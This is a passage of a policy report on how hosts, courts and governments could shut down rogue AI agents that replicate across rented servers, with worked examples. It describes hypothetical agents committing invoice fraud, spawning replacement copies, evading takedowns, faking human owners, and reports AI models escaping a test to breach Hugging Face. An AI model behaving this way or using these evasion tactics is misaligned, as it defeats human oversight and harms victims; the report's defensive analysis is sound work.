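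The strongest argument for blocking addresses comes from a 2023 discussion paper by the EU's intellectual property office, which OONI summarizes. Blocking an address may be the only practical measure when a host ignores complaints or a streaming app connects to servers without using a domain name. It may also be effective, because a few servers can supply many illegal services. The paper recommends that access providers exempt addresses known to serve many sites and limit each block to the live event. Spanish providers have mostly kept to the time limit, but the blocks on Cloudflare's addresses are hard to reconcile with the advice to exempt shared addresses.

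France has used a slower procedure since 2022. Its regulator verifies each request before access providers block anything, and every block has an end date. Sommese and colleagues note few complaints there about lawful sites being blocked and think the time limits are probably the reason. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking.

| | Strontium order | Piracy Shield | Spanish football order |
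|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant can add | Domain names | Domain names and addresses | Addresses |
| Who checks an addition beforehand | A special master | Nobody | No separate check by the court for each address |
| Who carries it out | American registries | Access providers in Italy | Access providers in Spain |
| Speed | No published times | Within 30 minutes | In time for the match |
| How long it lasts | Permanently | Until AGCOM lifts it | Usually until the match ends |
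| The server itself | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |

### A program that has no audience

None of these measures shuts down a server. When Sommese and colleagues contacted the blocked addresses, 51 percent still responded. Some of those may have belonged to new customers by then, and streamers had probably abandoned many of the addresses that did not respond. But any illegal stream still running at a blocked address remained available to viewers outside Italy.

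A two-hour block can ruin a football stream, which needs viewers while the match is on. The invented agent has no viewers and connects instead to its model supplier, a cryptocurrency service and the email system. Suppose every access provider in Italy blocks the agent's server in Singapore. An invoice to a bakery in Turin goes from that server to the company that runs the bakery's email, perhaps in Ireland, and the baker downloads it from there. The block doesn't stop the invoice because the baker never connects to the agent's server. The agent can also keep calling its model, since those connections don't pass through Italian access providers.

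Blocking would help in the few situations where an agent depends on people or machines inside the country connecting to it, or on connecting to them. If the invoices linked to a payment page on the agent's server, customers of Italian access providers could no longer open it, and some victims would keep their money. An agent that broke into household devices in Italy would have to reach them through those providers. An agent that depends on public attention, as the ones on Spore.fun do, would lose followers if people could not open its website.

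Seizing domain names has a similar limitation. Even Strontium had a program, X-Tunnel, that connected to its server by numeric address, so the domain seizures did not affect it. If the invented agent sent its invoices from its own domain, losing that domain would interrupt the fraud until the agent registered another for $10, but its program would keep running.

To stop the agent, a standing order would have to be addressed to the hosts. American courts have occasionally directed orders at hosts. In the case against the Rustock botnet, Microsoft obtained an order letting it work with US marshals to take servers from hosting companies. In May 2026, a court issued an injunction against sellers of fraudulent code-signing certificates, which make malware look trustworthy to Windows. According to internetcases (2026), that case involved more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft customer accounts, and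 the injunction named the hosting company Cloudzy and the domain registrar GoDaddy.

### There is no registry for servers

The Strontium order worked against .com names because a single American company keeps the master list. A customer in Moscow can register such a name through a seller in Panama and point it to a server in Malaysia, and a court in Virginia can still have it redirected. The court has no power over registries outside the United States, so in the 2017 judgment the judge could only "respectfully request" their help.

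No company keeps an equivalent list of the world's servers. The addresses on Italy's list belonged to 262 networks, and the 15 largest accounted for only 58 percent of them. Only 2.5 percent of the addresses were in Italy, where a court would have had direct power to order hosts to switch off the streams, while 38 percent were in the Netherlands. Italy can block all of the addresses because it gives the job to access providers, which are in Italy by definition, but the servers keep running.

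About 77 percent of the addresses were in the European Union. Sommese and colleagues therefore argue that rightsholders should take the streamers to court instead of blocking addresses. An EU-wide standing order addressed to hosts could in principle have reached most of the servers, but the production orders now available under the e-Evidence Regulation only obtain data.

Suppose the EU created such an order, hosts had to comply within 30 minutes, and rogue agents rented servers in the same places as the streamers. The order would remove about 77 percent of the copies almost immediately, but the rest would run on hosts outside its reach. If those hosts took 300 days to act and each copy made another every 24 hours, as in the earlier example, an average copy would lead to about 70 others, so the population would still grow.

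Companies abroad sometimes cooperate when an American court has power over something they need. In 2012, Microsoft sued Peng Yong, whose company in China ran a domain with 70,000 malicious subdomains, which criminals used for the Nitol botnet. A court in Virginia let Microsoft take over the domain. In the settlement that followed, Peng Yong's company got the domain back and had to find and block malicious subdomains. In another case, DotFree Group, a Czech company, agreed to disable malicious subdomains and check the identity of whoever registered them. Both companies' businesses depended on domain names. A host in Singapore with no American customers, bank account or domain would have less reason to settle.

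Otherwise, someone has to persuade the authorities in the host's country. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey write that judges restrict these orders to infrastructure well within their jurisdiction, and that providers outside the United States generally want a request from a government. Microsoft and the police combined the two approaches against the ZeroAccess botnet. According to Ifrah Law, an American injunction blocked traffic between computers in the United States and 18 addresses, while police in Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden executed search warrants and seized servers. The operation stopped the machines as well as the traffic, but six countries had to coordinate it without alerting the hackers beforehand.

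### Finding the next copy remains the bottleneck

A standing order shortens the approval step, which is only one part of takedown time. The table assumes that the agent needs one hour to restart and that its host always complies within 30 minutes of approval. The time investigators need to find each copy and the time approval takes both vary.

| Time to find the copy | Time to approve | Share of time the agent is running | Rentals in 30 days |
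|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 60% | 288 |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 98% | 14 |
| 10 days | None | 99.6% | 3 |
| 10 days | 2 days | 99.7% | 2 or 3 |

If investigators find each copy of the agent within an hour, automatic approval cuts the agent's running time by well over a third and makes it pay for 288 servers a month, which an agent with little money could not afford for long. If approval takes two days, as the modification did in the Amadey-StealC case, it has little effect on the agent. If finding each copy takes ten days, the median that Mandiant estimates for intrusions into companies, the speed of approval hardly matters. It would then make sense to keep the special master, because automatic approval would add the risk of switching off innocent customers' servers and gain almost nothing.

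Football rightsholders know when a match starts, and they can find streams by looking where viewers look, since streams have to be advertised to attract viewers. Investigators would lack this advantage because an agent that sends invoices has no reason to publish its address. They could look instead for traces that stay the same from one server to the next, such as a login key, a wallet that pays the hosts, or an account with a model supplier. A court could make these traces the order's test for new targets, much as Microsoft relied on Strontium's habits. The agent could change most of them, though replacing a wallet or an account is harder than replacing a server.

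The order could also go to the companies behind those traces. A US court could order an American model supplier to close the agent's current account and any later account with the same login key, files or pattern of requests. If the agent depends on a hosted model, the supplier is in a position similar to Verisign's. The supplier would see the new account when the agent restarts, so finding the next copy might take minutes instead of days. A court could similarly order stablecoin issuers to freeze new wallets that receive money from the old one. This approach fails if the agent runs its own model and holds a currency that no issuer can freeze.

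It is also unclear who the defendant would be. Microsoft's cases depend on people being behind the domains, even if nobody knows their names. The court has to give those people notice and a chance to respond before it can enter a default judgment. A tracking device in the emails to Strontium showed that someone had opened them at least 30 times. With a rogue agent, the John Does could be the people who launched it or who profit from it. If its owner has died and nobody receives the money, there may be no person whose conduct the court can forbid. Since the agent monitors its own inbox, it might read the summons and move before the next hearing.

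A standing order needs a plaintiff too. Dwyer and colleagues explain that technology companies can sue because the attacks force them to spend money on repairs and protection, or because the hackers misuse their trademarks. A company whose name appeared on the false invoices might be able to sue on similar grounds, but it would have to pay lawyers and analysts for as long as the agent kept returning. Microsoft was still obtaining orders against Strontium almost six years after the first one, and it had offered to pay for the special master indefinitely. Few victims of invoice fraud could afford that, so a government would probably have to bring the case.

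## Emergency protocols agreed in advance

A standing order works only on companies that a court can reach. An emergency protocol instead relies on terms that hosts, model suppliers, police forces or governments have accepted in advance. During an incident, a host in Singapore only has to check that a Dutch police officer's request meets those terms. The officer doesn't have to find out who reads urgent mail at the host, have the request translated, or argue about whether a foreign officer may make it.

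A protocol doesn't speed up detection, because nobody can invoke it until someone has noticed the agent. Monitoring is unreliable even on a company's own machines. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors in ten trials. The monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial, and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. A protocol also doesn't help when a host refuses to cooperate, whether it never signed or backs out during the emergency.

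### Twelve days to find the source

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no border or foreign court slowed the response, yet OpenAI took twelve days to find out that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's production servers on July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's corrected durations of about four and a half days for the whole campaign, counted from the first action the company could recover, and about two and a half days inside its own systems.

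Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says it did so "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on Saturday the 11th, almost as soon as the agents got in. On either account, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

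On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs behind it. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21, five days after Hugging Face did.

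A protocol could have shortened only part of this. If Hugging Face had known the OpenAI server's address by July 16, and there had been an agreed place to post such traces, OpenAI could have recognized its server that day and stopped the runs three days earlier. The agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on July 19, so those days mattered, but the intrusion at Hugging Face was already over.

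OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the incident. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents misusing an internal server during the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken control of the server and switched it off. The tests resumed on July 7, a day before the agents reached the internet.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The June 27 test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, that would no longer justify continuing if the alert counted as severe.

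An advance agreement could easily have prevented another delay. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it used American frontier models to analyze the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that it had since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, which supports defenders with its models. A protocol could give responders that access before an incident.

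### Seven points to settle

OpenAI could write the 30-minute rule on its own because it controls the machines. Hosts in several countries would have to agree on a trigger, who may invoke the protocol, the evidence required, the action to take, a deadline, an expiry date, and who is liable for mistakes.

The trigger may be the hardest part of an emergency protocol to agree on in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. A threshold based on damage is easy to justify, but it can't be met until the damage has happened, whereas one based on conduct can be met earlier. OpenAI's planned triggers for its own staff include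 attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. A hosting company sees much less of a customer's program than OpenAI sees of its models, but it could still check whether files it recently removed have reappeared on a new account.

Only a short list of people should be able to invoke the protocol, and recipients need a way to verify their identity, such as a digital signature. Otherwise, an agent that can convincingly pose as a customer could also pose as a police officer and use the protocol to have a security company's servers switched off.

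The evidence has to let the recipient find the program and test the requester's claim. In the Hugging Face case, two companies connected their investigations within a day through a few technical details: matching credentials, a server address, and an account with another company that appeared in both. A host could work with the server's address, the times of the suspicious connections, and fingerprints of the program's files (short codes computed from their contents). Karson and Koh, researchers at the policy institute IAPS, suggest in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that governments build a standard form from existing ones, such as the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents.

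*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating, from neutralization, which removes the threat permanently. A host can usually manage only containment. It can copy the server's disk and memory, then disconnect the machine from the network without deleting anything. If the request to disconnect it turns out to be wrong, the host can bring the customer back online in minutes.

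A deadline is of little use unless the agreement also specifies what happens when nobody answers. Otherwise, a request sent to a small host at three in the morning may wait until the office opens. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the paged staff don't respond within a short time. A host's software could similarly disconnect a server when a verified request has gone unanswered for an hour.

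The expiry date affects how strong the evidence has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is right, $H$ the harm that a pause prevents if it is, and $C$ the cost to an innocent customer if it isn't. On average, a pause does more good than harm when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose a pause would prevent $10,000 of fraud, and an online shop loses $2,000 for each day its server is down. A one-day pause is justified if the request has more than a 17 percent chance of being right. The threshold rises to 38 percent for a three-day pause and 86 percent for a thirty-day pause. Hosts can therefore act on fairly weak evidence if the pause is short, but extending it requires better evidence.

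Letting the pause expire automatically also has a risk. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, or may restart once containment relaxes. A judge should therefore be able to extend the pause, and investigators would have to use the first few days to look for backups and restart scripts.

The parties also have to decide who pays when a host disconnects the wrong customer. If a host acts on a mistaken request, its customer may sue, but if it ignores a correct one, the losses fall mostly on strangers. The host therefore has good reason to be slow unless the agreement makes the requester pay for mistakes or the host's contracts let it suspend service temporarily in response to such requests.

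### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose the agent that sends fraudulent invoices now runs as three copies, on rented servers in the Netherlands, Singapore and Chile. Each copy sends 20 invoices an hour. Every 30 minutes it checks on the other two, and if one is missing, it rents another server and starts a replacement. All three pay from one stablecoin wallet and use one account with an American model supplier.

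The Dutch and Singaporean hosts, the model supplier and the stablecoin issuer have signed a protocol with these terms. The Chilean host has not.

| Point | Term in the invented protocol |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A program is committing fraud or breaking into computers, and has already come back after a shutdown |
| Who may invoke it | Duty officers at listed police forces, with a digital signature |
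| Evidence | Server or account details, examples of the conduct, file fingerprints |
| Action | Preserve the data, then disconnect the server or suspend the account or wallet |
| Deadline | Answer within 30 minutes; act at the time the officer sets |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the action, unless a court extends it |
| Liability | The requesting state compensates customers for mistakes |

A Dutch officer has spent nine days tracing the invoices to the server in the Netherlands. The clock starts when she invokes the protocol.

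| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The officer sends the standard form to the Dutch host |
| 0:30 | The host has copied the server's disk and memory but leaves it running; its logs show regular connections to Singapore, Chile and the model supplier |
| 1:00 | The officer sends the form to the host in Singapore, the model supplier and the stablecoin issuer, and telephones the Chilean host |
| 1:30 | The Singaporean host finds the same files; the supplier and the issuer identify the account and the wallet |
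| 2:00 | The Chilean host replies that it needs an order from a Chilean court; the officer sets 3:00 as the time for everyone else |
| 3:00 | Both hosts disconnect their servers, the supplier suspends the account and the issuer freezes the wallet |
| 3:30 | The Chilean copy discovers that the others are gone and tries to rent replacements, but its payment fails |
| 75:00 | The measures lapse unless a court has extended them |

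The officer could have had the Dutch server disconnected at 0:30. Another copy would have noticed by 1:00 and had a replacement running about ten minutes later, on a host the officer didn't know about. She would have prevented about 13 invoices in those 40 minutes and then faced three copies again. Because everyone acts at 3:00 instead, no copy gets a warning while it can still pay for a replacement.

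The Chilean server is still running at the end, but its copy can't call a model or spend money because the copies relied on a shared account and wallet. If each copy ran its own downloaded model and paid in bitcoin, the Chilean copy could rent two new servers, and the agent would have three copies again by about hour five. The officer would then have to send Chile a request for mutual legal assistance. As calculated earlier, a few servers on slow hosts can sustain a whole population if the copies multiply.

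The protocol cuts the legal delay from months to three hours, but tracing still takes nine days. If the agent could restart an hour after each shutdown, and investigators needed nine days and three hours to remove it each time, it would be running 99.5 percent of the time. The agent stays offline only if the simultaneous action also removes what it needs to restart, or if the hosts use the fingerprints to recognize the next copy much sooner.

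### When nobody has been hurt

The invented agent has cost companies money but injured nobody. Its case is therefore not an emergency under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation or the American rule on voluntarily disclosing the contents of files to foreign police, since both require danger to people. The attack on Hugging Face might well not have qualified either, since the agents took credentials, data and source code.

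Two bills in the US Congress come closer to this case. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models in an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event". A stream of false invoices falls well short of a catastrophe, and a developer can't shut down a model whose weights the agent has downloaded. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. The seven-day deadline is longer than the agents' whole campaign at Hugging Face, which lasted less than five days.

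Researchers have proposed broader definitions. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The invoices endanger property, but one small server doesn't call for a large-scale response. A thousand copies might. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says a loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition, which Gruetzemacher adopts, doesn't mention injury, so an agent that keeps returning after dozens of shutdowns might fit it even if it had no victims. However, Gruetzemacher reads the definition as covering only catastrophic risks.

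The gap matters less for an agreement among companies than for a law. Companies whose contracts already let them suspend a customer don't need a legal emergency to do so, and they can choose a trigger as broad as those contracts allow. A government that wants to compel a host to act, or to hand over private files, still has to meet the legislature's definition of an emergency.

### Attribution in RAND's exercise

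A host can disconnect a server without knowing who is behind it, but governments may need to know before they can choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise at RAND. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

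Participants favored very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. For instance, warning China about the vulnerable systems would help the attacker if China was behind the attack, but if a rogue agent was behind it, China might be a victim that could help. Participants therefore wanted a way to attribute the attack quickly.

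Many participants also thought existing capabilities wouldn't be enough. If the attacker was a rogue agent, it had already spread so widely in the scenario that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The exercise can't show whether such a plan would work, because the scenario's designers decided how far the agents had spread. It is better evidence of how officials might disagree when they don't know who the attacker is.

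Somani and colleagues similarly recommend that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers practice their escalation procedures in regular exercises, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

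In July, Hugging Face shut out the agents before it knew who had sent them, and OpenAI stopped its test runs before it connected them with Hugging Face. A protocol for hosts could likewise require no evidence of who is responsible. The request would describe what the program does and where it runs, and investigators could look for its owner afterwards.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

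During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" but is otherwise nearly the same, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same commitment. The two governments also promised another round of talks in November.

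In their statements, the US and China each commit to setting up a channel, but not to reporting any particular incident, answering a message within a certain time, or having a server switched off. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Chinese statement gives few details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements up to November 17 didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert.

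The announcement settles at most part of one of the seven points, since it limits the channel to the two governments. A few days before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. If the governments keep that threshold, the channel would not cover an agent that sends false invoices from a server in Shanghai.

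The vagueness may be deliberate, or at least prudent. Karson and Koh had recommended a voluntary channel for communication only, with no enforceable commitments, because the two governments could agree on that soonest. They wanted it to carry technical facts and leave out accusations about who was responsible. The State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with frontier AI companies. China's foreign ministry could run it with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there.

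Such a channel could still save time. The existing telephone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the people who answer may know little about AI. An American official who could reach a Chinese specialist within minutes could pass on a server address and a file fingerprint. Chinese authorities and law would then determine whether the host disconnected the server. The channel might also help with the problem in RAND's exercise. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

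### False alarms, politics and hosts that stay out

A rule that favors acting first will sometimes stop legitimate activity. When OpenAI pauses its own test, it mostly disrupts its own work, but a host that pauses a server interrupts someone else's business, so the 30-minute presumption shouldn't carry over to hosts unchanged. Short pauses, preserved data and compensation reduce the harm, as does letting the host reject a request whose fingerprints don't match anything on the server. Failing to act can also do harm, as on June 27, when OpenAI's responders let a test continue that they would have done better to stop.

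In deciding what to authorize in advance, the size of a measure matters more than its speed. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidental losses of control, and deliberate, authorized escalation against a system that works against its controllers. A rogue agent that dodges shutdowns belongs in the second category, but waiting for high-level authorization would give it time to move. Disconnecting one rented server does little damage and is easy to reverse, so a protocol can reasonably authorize it in advance even against an adversary. Cutting off part of a country's network, which Gruetzemacher reserves for more severe incidents, should still need a deliberate decision.

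Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could call an exiled newspaper's server a rogue agent and have it disconnected just before an election. If the trigger covers only what a program does to other computers or to people's money, and never what it publishes, a host abroad can see that the request doesn't qualify. The rule gives less protection at home, where a host may not dare to refuse its own government.

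Governments can also use the channel itself as leverage. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defense link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Karson and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies and have staff use it routinely, so that it attracts less attention in a dispute. They also expect both governments to keep it open if each thinks it faces roughly the same risk. That is plausible if an agent attacks both countries, but less so if it attacks only one.

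If a state stays out of the protocol, investigators can still cut off a shared wallet or model account, as in the worked example, which leaves the last server running but useless to the agent. Companies can also join without their governments. If the Chilean host had signed on its own, and Chilean law allowed it to suspend the customer, the officer would not have needed a treaty with Chile. But if an agent has its own model and separate wallets, the only options Gruetzemacher sees are coordination between states or action that violates another state's sovereignty. Hosts with many legitimate customers may sign to protect their reputation. A host that attracts customers by ignoring complaints would lose business by signing, and a rogue agent is likely to end up on such a host.

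## Suspension under a provider's terms of service

A host can close a customer's account without a court order, a treaty or an emergency protocol if its contract with the customer allows it. The complaint can come from any country. If one of the invented agent's invoices reaches a bakery in Turin, the baker can email the host in Singapore directly, and the host can switch off the server as soon as an employee finds the evidence convincing.

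Suspension appears to take about two days from the complaint, based on the best figures for a server host. That is far quicker than mutual legal assistance, but slow compared with an agent that restarts in an hour. It also works only if someone complains and the host is willing to act.

The terms of a provider's contract can affect how quickly it suspends a service. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) gives an example from 2021 involving Freenom, a company that gave away domain names under .tk and four other endings. People who registered a free name counted only as its users and held no license to it, so Freenom could take it back without notice. The median phishing site under those endings disappeared within an hour of appearing on a blocklist, compared with 12 hours for .com. According to the study, the contract is probably the reason.

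### From complaint to suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosts to publish yearly figures on the complaints they receive. Worldstream is a Dutch company that rents out physical servers, which its customers manage themselves. Its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) is unusually detailed.

Complaints to Worldstream arrive by email or through a web form and should give the server's address, the times of the incidents and evidence such as logs. Staff log the complaint, check that the server is in their network, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. They then consider whether the activity appears to be illegal or to break the company's Acceptable Use Policy, which bans activities such as spam, malicious code and large-scale network abuse. If the complaint is sound, they may ask the customer to fix the problem by a deadline. If the customer doesn't, or the case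 is urgent, the company's options include "disabling access, restricting services, suspending services or terminating services".

Asking the customer first makes sense when someone has hacked an innocent company's website. But if a rogue agent controls the account, it can read the complaint, rent a server elsewhere and move there before the deadline. A complainant who suspects a rogue agent should tell the host why the case is urgent and ask it not to forward the complaint.

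In 2025, Worldstream received 8,265 notices and acted on one in five. The rate was 23 percent for notices about attacks, scanning and malware, and 33 percent for spam. Only 3 percent of rejections were because the customer had done nothing wrong. In four cases out of five, the complainant had written to the wrong company, hadn't identified the server, or hadn't sent enough evidence. An investigator with a correct address and good logs should succeed much more often than the average complainant.

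All 1,642 of Worldstream's actions followed a notice from outside the company. Worldstream recorded illegality as the basis for 1,641 of them and its terms and conditions for one. So although the contract lets Worldstream suspend a customer, the company almost always does so because the activity appears to be illegal. By contrast, Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) says that reviewers first check a complaint against the company's own policies and consider the law only if they find no violation.

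Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies for *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Few had a fixed procedure for complaints, and most left the decision to whoever handled the complaint. Almost all said they would remove material involved in ongoing phishing, spam or malware, and might take the website offline. If a report only warned that a customer's website was vulnerable, they usually forwarded it to the customer. They took reports with solid technical evidence seriously even from strangers, although some were suspicious of email addresses made of random characters.

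The number of complaints limits how carefully anyone can read them. One interviewee spoke of a "bajillion" tickets a day. According to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*, a transcription of the French company's figures, OVHcloud received almost 3.3 million reports between mid-February and the end of 2024, or more than 10,000 a day.

### Two days at one host, two weeks at a registrar

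Worldstream took a median of 48 hours to act on a notice. The median was 24 hours for the seven notices from trusted flaggers, which are organizations that national regulators have recognized for their expertise in finding illegal content. Worldstream doesn't publish the slowest cases.

Researchers have better data on domain names, because anyone can check whether a name still works. *INFERMAL* (2025) tracked phishing domains that criminals had registered themselves and reported 768 of them to 22 registrars, companies that sell domain names. SIDN's *Transparency Report 2025* covers malicious names under .nl, the Dutch country domain, which SIDN manages.

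| What came down | When the clock starts | Typical time | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' services at Worldstream, 2025 | A notice arrives | Median of 48 hours | Not published |
| Malicious activity on .nl names, SIDN, 2025 | A report arrives | Average of 20 hours | Not published |
| Reported phishing domains, *INFERMAL* | The domain appears on a blocklist | Average of 70 minutes | 17 hours |
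| Phishing domains at 20 much-abused registrars, 2021, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* | The domain appears on a blocklist | Medians from 1 hour at the fastest registrars | Median of 14 days at the slowest |

These times don't include how long the agent or phishing site ran before anyone noticed it. Removing a domain name is also a smaller step than switching off a server, so the times for domain names are probably a best case.

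A provider with a short median time to suspension can still have a few very slow cases. At the Russian registrar REG.RU in 2021, the median was one hour, but the average was 56 hours. If a host had the same record, an agent that needed one hour to restart would be online 98 percent of the time.

If every host took 48 hours on average to suspend an account, the same agent would again be online 98 percent of the time and would need about 15 accounts a month. It could also multiply without the few very slow hosts that growth depended on in the earlier calculation, because a copy that lasts 48 hours and makes another every 24 leaves two others.

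Complaints made little difference in the phishing study. The domains that the researchers didn't report lasted 61 minutes on average, slightly less than the reported ones. *INFERMAL* suggests that registrars may subscribe to lists of known phishing sites and act on those, or that other people had already complained. If the lists are the reason, hosts might be able to detect rogue agents in a similar way, by subscribing to a shared list of file fingerprints and checking new servers against it, although many hosts can't see customers' files.

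At the slow end, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that clickbait PDFs stayed online for an average of six months on object storage, a type of cloud file storage. The invented agent also keeps its backup with a storage service. A complaint about the backup is even less likely than one about a clickbait PDF, because nobody visits an encrypted backup or receives spam from it.

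A high removal rate may also depend on one company. Point de Contact, a French association that reports illegal content, became a trusted flagger in March 2025. According to its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026), 97 percent of its 29,640 notifications that year led to removal, but the figure falls to 73 percent without OVHcloud. These figures imply that OVHcloud received about nine tenths of the notifications and removed nearly all the content reported to it.

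### A customer that pays and breaks no rule

Suppose a woman runs a translation agent on a server rented from Worldstream. She dies, and the agent keeps taking jobs and paying its bills. It sends no spam and attacks nobody, so nothing on Worldstream's list of banned activities applies. The company restricts a service when it has "specific information indicating possible illegality, abuse or a serious breach" of its terms, and here it would have none. It probably wouldn't notice her death anyway. Stivala and colleagues found that hosts monitor their machines mainly to keep them running well, so even a hacked server can go unnoticed if it uses no more resources than expected.

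If an agent opened its own account, the host may have better grounds for suspension. *The Agent Economy* points out that an agent has no legal status and can't enter a binding agreement without a person or company to sponsor it. Worldstream asks individuals for identity documents and companies for an extract from the trade register, so the agent would have had to give false details. The host could close the account for that reason once it found out. But the translator's details were correct when she gave them, and her heirs may have taken over the contract without knowing it exists.

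A host could close this gap with a clause requiring each customer to name someone who can stop the program and who will answer the host within, say, three days. If nobody answered, the host could suspend the server without proving any harm. The clause would also help with the fraudulent invoices, because an employee in Singapore wouldn't have to work out whether an Italian bakery owed the money. The main drawback is that customers who were ill or on vacation might miss the deadline, so the host should keep their data and restore the server when they reply.

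An agent could answer the host's email itself to stay online. Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, to have a human owner and a designated heir. In their scenario, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, and names one of its own wallets as the heir. Its paperwork is then in order even though the listed owner doesn't exist. Asking the responsible person to pause the program for a minute would also prove little, since the agent could pause itself.

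The clause would therefore be most useful against agents that people have abandoned or forgotten, which have no plan for deceiving the host. It would be less useful against an agent that is trying to survive, though each fake person would cost it money and give investigators another trace to follow.

### Hosts that don't act, and hosts that can't

A provider's terms of service may allow it to suspend a customer without requiring it to. A small server brings in $5 to $10 a month, which is less than it costs to have an employee spend an hour on a complaint. Stivala and colleagues' interviewees cited low prices and the number of tickets as reasons for doing as little as possible on each case. But a host loses almost nothing by closing a small account, and some hosts act on principle. One owner said, "We don't want our machines to attack other machines."

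Some hosts make money by leaving malicious content online. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes a range from hosts that remove such content within hours to "bulletproof" ones that seem to ignore every complaint. A complainant can still write to the companies that connect a bulletproof host to the internet, since they also have contracts with it. But if they cut it off, all of its customers go offline, including any lawful ones.

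A domain name registry can step in when a host does nothing. In 2025, SIDN, the .nl registry, sent alerts about 3,724 names to their owners, hosts and registrars. In 413 cases they didn't act promptly enough, and SIDN made the name unreachable itself. Servers have no central registry, so nobody can do the same when a host ignores a complaint.

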